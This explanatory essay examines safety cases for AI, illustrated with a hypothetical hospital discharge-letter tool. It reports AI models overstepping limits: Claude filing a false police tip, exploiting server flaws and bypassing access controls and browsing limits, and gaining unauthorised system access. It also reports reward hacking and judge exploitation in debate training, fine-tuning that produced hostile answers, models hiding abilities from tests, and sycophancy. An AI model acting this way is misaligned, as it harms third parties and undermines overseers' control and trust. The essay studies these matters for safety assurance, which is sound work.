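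Buhl and colleagues don't claim that their argument works yet. They know of no robust way to ensure that a model doesn't hold back its best strategies during training, and they expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts. They restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, though they hope to extend it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has since set out the debate method the argument relies on. It gives theoretical reasons to expect correct behaviour in most cases but leaves practical training experiments to future work. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task properly) and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the sketch's four authors, add that debate has no satisfactory way to combine pieces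 of evidence whose errors are related. A regulator combining 100 hospitals' reports about the same model would have that problem too.

### The harm of withholding a useful tool

The limits discussed so far cover only the tool's errors, but keeping a useful tool off the wards also harms patients. If letters written by hand harm 20 patients a year and the tool would harm 10, a six-month delay for further testing harms five more patients. If the tests lead to an improvement that prevents two harms a year, that improvement takes two and a half years to make up for the delay. This is a strong reason to test while a few hospitals already use the tool, provided that it is better than the old practice. If nobody has measured how many patients the old practice harms, the estimate of five is only an assumption.

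An AI system in use can also be too cautious. The discharge tool might refuse to summarise complicated records. *RADE* observes that such refusals do the operator little harm but leave the user to do the work. A doctor who has to write the longest letters by hand at the end of a shift may make more mistakes than the tool would have.

The main objection to weighing benefits against harms is that they may fall to different people. The firm earns money, the hospital saves doctors' time, and the patient whose letter is wrong suffers the bleeding. For this reason, *RADE* counts damage to everyone affected, not just the operator's costs, and treats revenue as at best a rough measure of benefit. Habli and colleagues want the ethics part of a safety case to show how the people affected, or their representatives, can understand and accept such trade-offs. When HSE assessed nuclear power stations,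 it considered only the safeguards and left Parliament to weigh the benefits against the risks. A software firm and a hospital manager have much less authority than Parliament to make that choice for patients.

Unequal effects can exist even among patients. Suppose the tool helps people with short stays and is worse than doctors at long records:

| Harmed patients a year | Short stays | Long stays | Total |
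|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write every letter | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| The tool drafts every letter | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| The tool drafts letters for short stays only | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Using the tool for everyone halves total harm but harms a third more long-stay patients, who were probably the sickest already. Someone who looked only at the total might approve this without considering the third row, where fewer patients come to harm and neither group is worse off than before.

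## Who keeps the safety case true after release?

Whoever approves the discharge tool relies on figures that somebody measured with one version of the model, one set of instructions and a certain group of hospitals. After a change to a system's design, operation or surroundings, the evidence in its safety case may describe a system that no longer exists, as *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains. Four kinds of change could do this to the discharge tool:

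| What changes | Example | Who knows first | Figure that may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The laboratory replaces version 3.2 with version 3.3 | Laboratory | The firm's omission rate |
| The instructions | The firm shortens its instructions to cut costs | Firm | The laboratory's error rates, which assume the recommended instructions |
| The users | New doctors arrive who have never written a discharge letter by hand | Hospital | The hospital's catch rate |
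| The setting | A ward starts recording stopped medicines on a different page | Hospital | The firm's omission rate |

The organisation that knows about the change isn't the one whose figure it affects, except when the users change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that other companies' models can change without notice, so a firm that builds on one can't freeze the configuration it tested. In the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues dealt with this by limiting the safety case to the model as RobotCorp had configured it, and treating the model the laboratory supplied as part of the surroundings. A new version from the laboratory is then a change in the surroundings, like a new record form, and the customer has to watch for it.

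A safety case can also include expiry conditions. The sample case by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, plus some further training, and requires a new case once the model has improved by more than that. Developers' published policies are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) commends one developer's promise to update safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", but recommends more detail on what would make an update necessary.

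### Figures with limits

A dynamic safety case links its claims to measurements from the system in use. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), Denney and Pai are most concerned about "practical drift". Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. On clear, dry days, an airport might let it stray further from the centreline before a safety system intervenes, to get more aircraft through. Nothing goes wrong, so people relax other safeguards too. The risk is soon higher than anyone approved, although the safety record is still perfect. A ward where doctors stop opening the history page on busy evenings would drift in the same way.

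UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators to detect such changes. An indicator is a measured figure with a limit, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the figure crosses the limit, the claim no longer holds. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator is within the limit. Denney and Pai also specify an exposure, the number of uses or hours over which to count.

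Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Keeping that distance supports the more important claim that the car won't hit anyone. If one car often comes closer than a metre, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault. The same comparison would help with the discharge tool. A rise in omissions at one hospital suggests a local cause, such as a new form, while a rise at all 100 suggests a problem with the model or the firm's software.

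Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, and leading indicators warn of harm before it happens. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. They would be nearly useless for the discharge tool, since each hospital expects one harmed patient in ten years. A leading indicator might be the share of records in an unfamiliar format. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, a car system whose safety case is combined with a monitor for inputs unlike the system's training data. A similar monitor could detect a redesigned record form on the first day it is used.

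### An indicator for the discharge tool

The firm's most important claim is that at most 0.1% of drafts omit a medication change. An indicator for it might read:

- Metric: Omissions that pharmacists find when they compare drafts with the full record.
- Exposure: 10,000 drafts a month, 100 of them chosen at random from each hospital.
- Limit: 18 omissions.
- Configuration: The firm stores the model version, the instructions and the record format with every draft.
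- Response: If pharmacists find more than 18, the firm withdraws the claim and tells all 100 hospitals within a day. If the rise began with an update, it restores the previous version. Until it finds the cause, a pharmacist at each hospital checks every letter for a patient on blood thinners.
- Owner: The firm, because only the firm has a contract with the laboratory and with every hospital.

At an omission rate of 0.1%, pharmacists would find ten omissions in an average month, and the count would exceed the limit by chance about once in 12 years. If the rate doubled, the count would exceed the limit in 62% of months, and the chance of this happening at least once within three months would be about 94%. Two or three extra patients would come to harm in those three months. The reading would take each hospital a little over eight hours a month.

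When the data are sampled, a crossed limit is strong evidence against the claim but does not quite refute it. The firm should still act as if the claim were false, because missing a real problem harms patients, which is worse than doing some unnecessary checking.

This indicator doesn't measure how well the doctors catch omissions. To measure that, the pharmacists would also have to read the signed letters. Their sample would contain about 120 omissions a year, of which doctors should miss about 12. If the doctors' catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, they would miss about 24, and the firm would probably notice, but only after a year. A hospital could find out sooner by planting known omissions in some drafts and, before each letter goes out, correcting any that the doctor missed. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens.

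Ratiu and colleagues also recommend an alarm for gaps in the indicators. If a patient comes to harm while every indicator is within its limit, the set is incomplete and someone has to find out what is missing. For vehicles, they describe responses ranging from lower speeds to grounding the whole fleet. Similarly, the firm could restrict the tool to short stays before considering switching it off. Indicators can also justify fewer precautions. Denney and Pai want measurements to show which safeguards an operator can relax without making the system less safe. A hospital that had measured its omissions for two years could honestly make that argument.

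### From the patient back to the model

Suppose a patient bleeds because the family doctor renewed a blood thinner. To trace the bleeding to the model, someone has to connect it to the letter, the letter to the draft, the draft to the text the software sent, and that text to a version of the model. The hospital has the patient's record, the firm has the drafts and logs, and the laboratory has only the model.

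Patient confidentiality, trade secrets and the fear of lawsuits keep these records apart. But the laboratory could learn a lot from a hospital report that left out the patient's name and diagnosis and gave the model version, the length of the text, the type of error and the position of the missing line.

The firm's logs also have to last long enough. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a monitoring platform for chest X-ray software at two NHS trusts. The platform kept raw data for 30 days. At one trust the researchers extracted their data after that, so they could not report two of the three things they had set out to monitor there. A hospital that starts to investigate a bleed six months after a letter would have the same problem if the logs were kept for only 30 days.

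### What incident reports catch

Doctors have long been asked to report harm that they can't be sure about. In 1999, American officials suspended use of a new rotavirus vaccine less than a year after its launch, following 15 reports of a bowel obstruction in infants. So few reports were enough because the condition was rare and appeared soon after vaccination.

The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was on the market for more than five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but these are common among the older people who took it, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to blame the drug. Clinical trials established the risk by comparing patients who took rofecoxib with patients who didn't.

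A bleed in a patient on blood thinners is much more like a heart attack in an elderly patient than a blocked bowel in a baby. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of side-effect reporting in 2006 and found that doctors and patients typically failed to report 94% of reactions. If harm from the discharge tool went unreported at the same rate, the firm would receive one report every 20 months from the ten patients harmed each year. The real rate would probably be lower, because a doctor usually knows which drugs a patient took but may not know that software drafted a letter.

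Aviation does better because it combines reports with a duty to investigate and the power to order repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the industry investigates all incidents, and that the American regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive that every operator of the aircraft must follow. They cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But the process depends on somebody noticing an incident. A reporting scheme for the discharge tool would be worth having for strange, obvious errors, such as a letter about the wrong patient.

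### Pooled monitoring

Someone has to count cases across many hospitals to find harm that looks ordinary. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry does this for software that reads medical images, measuring how often the software's output agrees with the radiologist's report. The College's 2026 guidance, issued with a society for imaging informatics, also recommends that each facility test tools locally, keep a list of tools and versions, watch for drift and define rules for when to stop using a tool. *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (2026) calls this monitoring an important first step, but argues that it can't explain why a tool's performance changed unless someone also checks whether the images changed.

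Agreement between a professional and the software is also a risky measure when the professional has seen the software's answer. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the software's findings on chest X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. The rate of agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Neither supplier updated its software during the study, and the researchers drew the X-rays at random from a fixed set, so better software can't explain the rise. The researchers suspect growing automation bias, but the readers may instead have learned, correctly, that the software was usually right. With so few readers, the result is only suggestive. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

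Still, a registry that recorded only agreement would have counted this rise as an improvement. Counting how many drafts doctors sign unchanged would be the same mistake for the discharge tool. The pharmacists in the indicator above should therefore read the record before they see the draft.

The platform's design solves much of the privacy problem. Each trust processes its own images and shares only totals, which don't identify any patient. The 100 hospitals could share their monthly counts the same way, as long as the firm reports them separately for each version of the model. If the counts were combined and 80 hospitals still ran an old version, their results could hide a fault in the new one.

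### Notice, fixed versions and staged release

The laboratory could also make changes less surprising. The simplest way is to tell the firm before updating the model, early enough for the firm to run the old and new versions on the same records. Medical-device regulators are developing a stricter arrangement, the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes in advance what it may change and how it will test the change. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions these plans among the rules for manufacturers.

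A fixed version is better still for the evidence, because the firm's figures still apply to the model it uses. But it also keeps every fault, and the laboratory eventually withdraws it. The firm then has to move forward several model generations at once, perhaps at a time it didn't choose.

In a staged release, a few hospitals receive the new version first. Suppose an update multiplies omissions by ten, enough to harm 100 patients a year if every hospital used it. In a month, it would harm about eight people at full scale, but the expected number at five typical hospitals is 0.4. Pharmacists who read 500 drafts at those five would find about five omissions, ten times the usual rate of one per 1,000 drafts. The first five should include a hospital with long stays and one that relies on free-text notes, or the trial may miss the patients most at risk.

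The methods differ most in how they deal with people:

| Method | An update multiplies omissions by ten | Doctors check a little less carefully each month |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | About one report every two months | Almost no reports |
| Monthly audit of drafts | Alarm at the first full count | No alarm |
| Audit of signed letters | Alarm, if somebody also compares the drafts | Alarm after about a year |
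| Notice of changes | The firm can test the update before hospitals get it | No help |
| Fixed version | No effect until the laboratory withdraws the old version | No help |
| Staged release | Harm mostly limited to the first hospitals | No help |

Only the audit of signed letters detects the slow change in the doctors, and it needs the most work from the hospitals. A firm that wanted to appear diligent could adopt all the other measures and still miss that change.

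### A false police tip, reported after 81 days

Events at Anthropic in 2026 suggest that closing the gaps between organisations isn't enough to prevent slow detection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes how Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases Claude submitted a sensitive form. In others it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a fee or access token to reach data, or used link shorteners to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

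On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam. Anthropic said that most of the behaviour was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and that it was changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for internal evaluations.

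Anthropic had trained the model, was running it and held the transcripts. Neither a contract nor patient privacy prevented it from examining them. The police also had a record of the tip, so both they and Anthropic held the evidence for 81 days.

A more serious incident took longer to find. During security tests in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's system. An evaluation partner had connected the test to the internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions described a simulation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such incidents but missed this one. Staff discovered the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had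 Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

Both episodes happened in testing and internal use, which a company may watch less closely than a product, and we know about them because Anthropic chose to publish them. We therefore can't infer from them how long a typical fault stays hidden, but they show that a company can store all the evidence without knowing what is in it. The January incident was discovered because someone outside the company had asked for the transcripts. For the hospitals, that is a reason to give the pharmacists' counts to an independent body every month, whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

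### When the developer can't take the model back

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that training produces. The developer receives no logs, can't withdraw a faulty version and can't stop anyone from modifying the model. Expiry conditions like those of Buhl and colleagues are much less useful here because they help only someone who can take the model out of use. The developer could publish a warning about a fault, like an airworthiness directive, but wouldn't know who needed to read it and couldn't make them act.

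With open weights, the software firm could run the model inside each hospital, so that no patient record left the building. It could also keep its tested version for as long as it liked, with no unannounced updates. But it would have to do all the maintenance, including the search for faults that a laboratory might otherwise have found and repaired.

The firm might also want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples such as old discharge letters. This can change the model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some open-weight models changed similarly but less strongly. The effect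 disappeared when the examples made clear that the flawed code was for a security class. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports such answers in up to half of cases for some models.

Discharge letters are much more benign training material, so the firm shouldn't expect hostile drafts. But testing the task it trained the model for may not reveal what else the training changed, so for its safety case the firm would have to repeat the laboratory's safety tests as well as its own count of omissions.

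A safety case for releasing an open-weight model can't rely on safeguards, because users can remove them, or on the model's good behaviour, because fine-tuning can alter it. It needs an inability argument, which shows that the model can't cause serious harm even after someone has tried to make it dangerous. OpenAI tested this in 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, when Eric Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk, and added only slightly to what other open-weight models could already do in biology.

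The strength of an argument of this kind depends on how hard someone has tried to defeat it, and someone with better methods may succeed a year later. The comparison with existing models has a further weakness, because each release raises the baseline against which developers judge the next one. A long series of small increases could then add up to a large one without any single release looking unacceptable.

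A developer can also try to make the model harder to modify. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a model's training data. The model then resisted 10,000 steps of further training on such text, with no loss in its other abilities. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. This method protects against one known misuse, but it would not help with medicines missing from a letter.

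For ordinary errors, the developer's best option is a narrow claim about the exact file it published. The developer can state the error rates of the unmodified weights and the test conditions, and include a digital fingerprint that lets the firm confirm it has the same file. Once the firm fine-tunes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the firm must measure the error rates again itself. Buhl and colleagues also want the scope of a safety case to specify whether the developer releases the weights.

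## Do safety cases make systems safer, or only better documented?

Keeping a safety case accurate takes audits, retests and notices of every update. This work is worthwhile only if safety cases help prevent harm. The best-known evidence that they can fail to do so comes from a British military aircraft. Three organisations had worked on its safety case, but none dealt with the fault that destroyed the aircraft.

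### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot duct in a part of the fuselage with no fire suppression system. The manufacturer had fitted the duct in about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 added to the danger.

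The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, reports that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the hazard analysis. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the duct was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately didn't tell its customer how much of the analysis was unfinished.

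The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, had put a relatively junior person in charge, didn't read BAE's reports carefully, and later rated the duct hazard "tolerable". The independent adviser, a defence company called QinetiQ, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. Its approval therefore gave the ministry no more reason for confidence than the manufacturer's analysis alone.

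The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod might have noticed the gaps. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that nobody at their base had helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. Most of those who did work on it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. A hospital could make the same mistake by approving the discharge tool's safety case without asking a ward doctor how long anyone spends reading a draft.

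The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* interprets the inquiry as naming safety cases a major contributor to the accident. That overstates the safety case's role, since the duct would have been just as hot without one. The document did add reassurance, which may have mattered when people judged warnings such as a ruptured duct on another Nimrod in November 2004. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made that judgement in hindsight, but he was also the harshest critic of this particular safety case.

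The problem extended beyond one project. Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases, including excessive length, obscure language and audits that checked the process but not the content. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where one witness told him that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice.

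### Authors who look for support

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, criticises the safety case method itself for encouraging confirmation bias. An author who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and tend to overlook other evidence. In the hospital example, an author at the software firm who wants to show that doctors catch most omissions will cite the study in which 20 doctors reviewed drafts with planted errors, but has little reason to find out how many real drafts doctors sign within 30 seconds.

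Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a similar worry about AI companies. He expects that writing a safety case would in practice lead researchers to argue that their model is safe, and that this would make their thinking worse. He would rather have companies collect and report evidence about the risks, because experts disagree strongly about them. He also fears that researchers writing a safety case will design tests that would change nobody's plans even if the results showed danger.

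Joshua Clymer, who led an early paper on AI safety cases, reports the opposite experience. He says that thinking about safety cases clarified his own ideas, for example about failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. Both Clymer and Greenblatt draw on expectation or experience, and neither offers a study. Clymer does agree with Greenblatt that reports on risks are the better approach in the near term. Companies can write them with less work, and governments are more likely to accept them.

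### Why the evidence is thin

Leveson's 2011 paper attracted attention mainly for its claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Peter Wilkinson of the consultancy Noetic Group replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she hadn't substantiated this and that North Sea data didn't support it.

Comparisons of accident rates are weak evidence for or against safety cases. Governments have tended to require safety cases in industries that were already dangerous, so those industries may have more accidents whether or not the method works. Governments have also often introduced the requirement just after a disaster, when accidents would probably have become less frequent anyway.

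Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases for AI, concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) take the danger of confirmation bias seriously, but point out that most other safety activities haven't been shown to be worth their cost either. This is a fair reply to anyone who singles out safety cases, but it is less helpful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for a safety case or a pharmacist.

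Researchers in this field also tend to test their ideas on examples. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* notes that people who propose ways to calculate confidence usually present one plausible illustration instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

A proper trial of safety cases would be difficult, but diffuse failures make it easier than it would be for aircraft. Suppose 50 of the hospitals wrote full safety cases for the discharge tool, the other 50 wrote none, and safety cases halved the harm. About 2.5 patients a year would be harmed in the first group and five in the second. With the same statistical standards as before (5% false alarms and 80% power), researchers would need more than nine years to detect the difference, even if they recognised every harm. If they counted faulty letters instead, they would need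 about 471,000 signed letters from each group, which each group would produce in less than six months. Reading them would take nearly 40,000 hours per group, and researchers would need more letters if hospitals differed much from one another.

### Four ways to make authors look for faults

Supporters of safety cases have several answers to the charge of confirmation bias. The most direct is to require whoever writes the case to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* includes the flawed argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went well. This resembles the Nimrod team's reliance on 30 years of flying, which a reviewer with a list of such mistakes might have challenged. But the taxonomy draws on only ten papers and six safety arguments. It reports that published safety cases often mentioned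 no defeaters, and it describes current searches as unstructured, with some organisations searching once and others repeatedly.

Language models can help with this search. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one at a time and without background on the systems. One case concerned the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams, and the other a drone's battery. Of the 123 defeaters that human analysts had listed, the model fully identified more than half, partly identified over a third, and missed 17. It also suggested five plausible new ones for the drone, including the need to repeatedly avoid birds, which are known to attack drones.

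The 17 misses are more informative than the hits. Many were doubts about an assumption that the claim took for granted. For example, one claim said that the collider's equipment would respond to the loss of a certain signal. The analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but the model didn't. For the discharge tool, a similar failure would be to list many reasons why a draft might not match the record without asking whether the record is complete.

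Current models would probably do much better than GPT-3.5. But the experiment measured agreement with human analysts, so it can't reveal doubts that both the model and the analysts missed. Gohar and colleagues also mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints, but don't count them. A long list of weak objections could distract a reviewer from a serious one.

Independent review is an older remedy, and it can fail, as it did with the Nimrod. QinetiQ was nominally independent but did not do the reviewing. By contrast, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case spent three months on it and found doubts that the case hadn't listed. Evidently, reviewers who read the evidence can find flaws, but these two examples don't establish how often they find the most important ones.

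Another proposal, from Clymer and colleagues, is for a third party to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides as in a trial. Regulators would fund the critics well enough that the risk case received at least as much expert effort as the safety case. For the discharge tool, a pharmacist might get the same data as the firm and a month to show how the tool will harm patients.

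The term "risk case" comes from Haddon-Cave, but he meant something else by it. He wanted to rename safety cases to remind authors that they are managing risks and shouldn't assume safety. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that they were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is a good objection to borrowing the name, but it is little evidence about whether a trial with two sides would work, because the ministry rejected a different idea. I expect the adversarial version to find more faults than renaming safety cases would, though nobody seems to have compared them.

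Finally, engineers can begin the safety case while they are still designing the system. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had to reconstruct the reasoning behind an aircraft that was already decades old. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York told the inquiry that such reverse engineering is counterproductive. At the design stage, the software firm could still decide to send the model the history page, whereas after release it might be tempted to argue that leaving the page out is acceptable. The engineering logic of this reply is sound, but no controlled comparison of early and late safety cases supports it.

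### The York engineers and the authors of AI safety cases

In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues argued that most safety cases for frontier AI ignore this last lesson. Their starting point is that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power, aviation and other industries. If the researchers don't adopt those industries' techniques, the industries' experience gives them no support. (Given how little anyone has measured, that experience is a weaker recommendation than either side implies.)

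Critics mainly object that AI safety cases start at deployment. A developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing dangerous and concludes it is safe to release. The critics argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the case for its safety. They acknowledge that some AI papers discuss earlier stages, but say those papers give little detail.

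Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. Many of the papers count only catastrophes, which Clymer and colleagues define as, for example, billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether training a model towards a goal slightly different from the intended one becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions, and who decides.

They also think some of the borrowed notation is misused. They cite a published argument that places test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. A safety case can leave out the reasoning when a step is obvious, but this step is not obvious.

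Clymer and colleagues' framework does include some hazard analysis, modelled on failure modes and effects analysis. The developer describes the whole system and its setting, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. The developer then works out how each part could cause one of those outcomes alone, and how several parts could do so together.

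Safety cases for AI begin with capability because showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability can be enough to make the case. If a model couldn't help anyone build a biological weapon even without restrictions, its developer doesn't need to explain every decision in its training. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a weak early model, as an example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The hazards are also new. A more capable model might hide its abilities during a test, which an aircraft engine can't do. And because there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, a red team has to imagine how one might happen and then test whether the model could carry out the steps.

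These answers work best for weak models. Clymer and colleagues expect that as models improve, developers will no longer be able to argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, and will have to argue instead that it is under control or can be trusted. The model's training then matters a great deal, and York's criticism becomes much stronger. OpenAI's September guidelines, which call for safety documentation before certain training runs continue, are a step towards what York wants.

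York's approach doesn't automatically solve the problem of diffuse failures. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human feedback to make it less willing to help with weapons. They note that this may make the model more sycophantic, and that the person responsible may choose to accept that risk. That could be reasonable for a laboratory worried about weapons, but a hospital whose tool repeats doctors' mistaken diagnoses would bear the consequences of a choice it didn't make. The example is also only an illustration built from published research, so it doesn't show that the method would catch more faults in a real model.

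### When an AI writes the safety case

Both sides assume that people learn something from writing a safety case. Gohar and colleagues mention that researchers had tried using GPT-4 to construct safety cases by 2024, and today's models can produce far more polished ones. Barrett and colleagues (2026) warn that although a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, an AI can now write a coherent one that no person understands. Companies in a hurry also have less time to check it.

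An AI that works inside the organisation assessing it could influence the review, make the argument too complex to follow, or create pressure to approve it. Even without such intent, its ordinary mistakes could end up in the evidence.

Barrett and colleagues therefore want the decision-maker to write a "personal understanding statement", which is itself a small safety case. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". The decision-maker has to show an understanding of four things: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision and its consequences, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they must demonstrate five abilities. A hospital's safety officer might face questions like these, which are invented:

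| Ability | Question about the discharge tool |
|---|---|
| Reason | Why should an error rate from three teaching hospitals apply to our wards? |
| Explain | How would you describe the argument to a ward doctor, without help from an AI? |
| Predict | What happens to the error rate if a ward records stopped medicines on a new page? |
| Challenge | Which assumption is most likely to be wrong? |
| Revise | What further evidence would we need before using the tool for longer stays? |

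The decision-maker can take parts of the argument on trust, but has to explain why that trust is justified. They also record even vague unease in the statement, as a prompt to look for facts that someone has played down.

Such a statement might have helped with the Nimrod. The ministry's team would have had to explain why it trusted QinetiQ's approval, and an obvious question would have been which reports QinetiQ had read. It would have helped much less if the team had treated it as one more form to fill in.

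The evidence so far comes from the RobotCorp trial, whose participants never took the tests they had designed. But they reported that preparing the statements made them admit gaps in their knowledge, even though they had worked on the safety case themselves. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they were also developing the method.

Nobody yet knows what score should count as a pass, or whether people who pass make better decisions. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how far trust can extend. A chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the engineers relied on an AI to write the argument, everyone above them could make honest statements even though nobody understood it.

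Researchers could start with a fairly small experiment. They could give two groups of hospital safety officers a safety case with the same planted faults, ask only one group to write the statement and take the tests, and count the faults each group finds before approving the tool.
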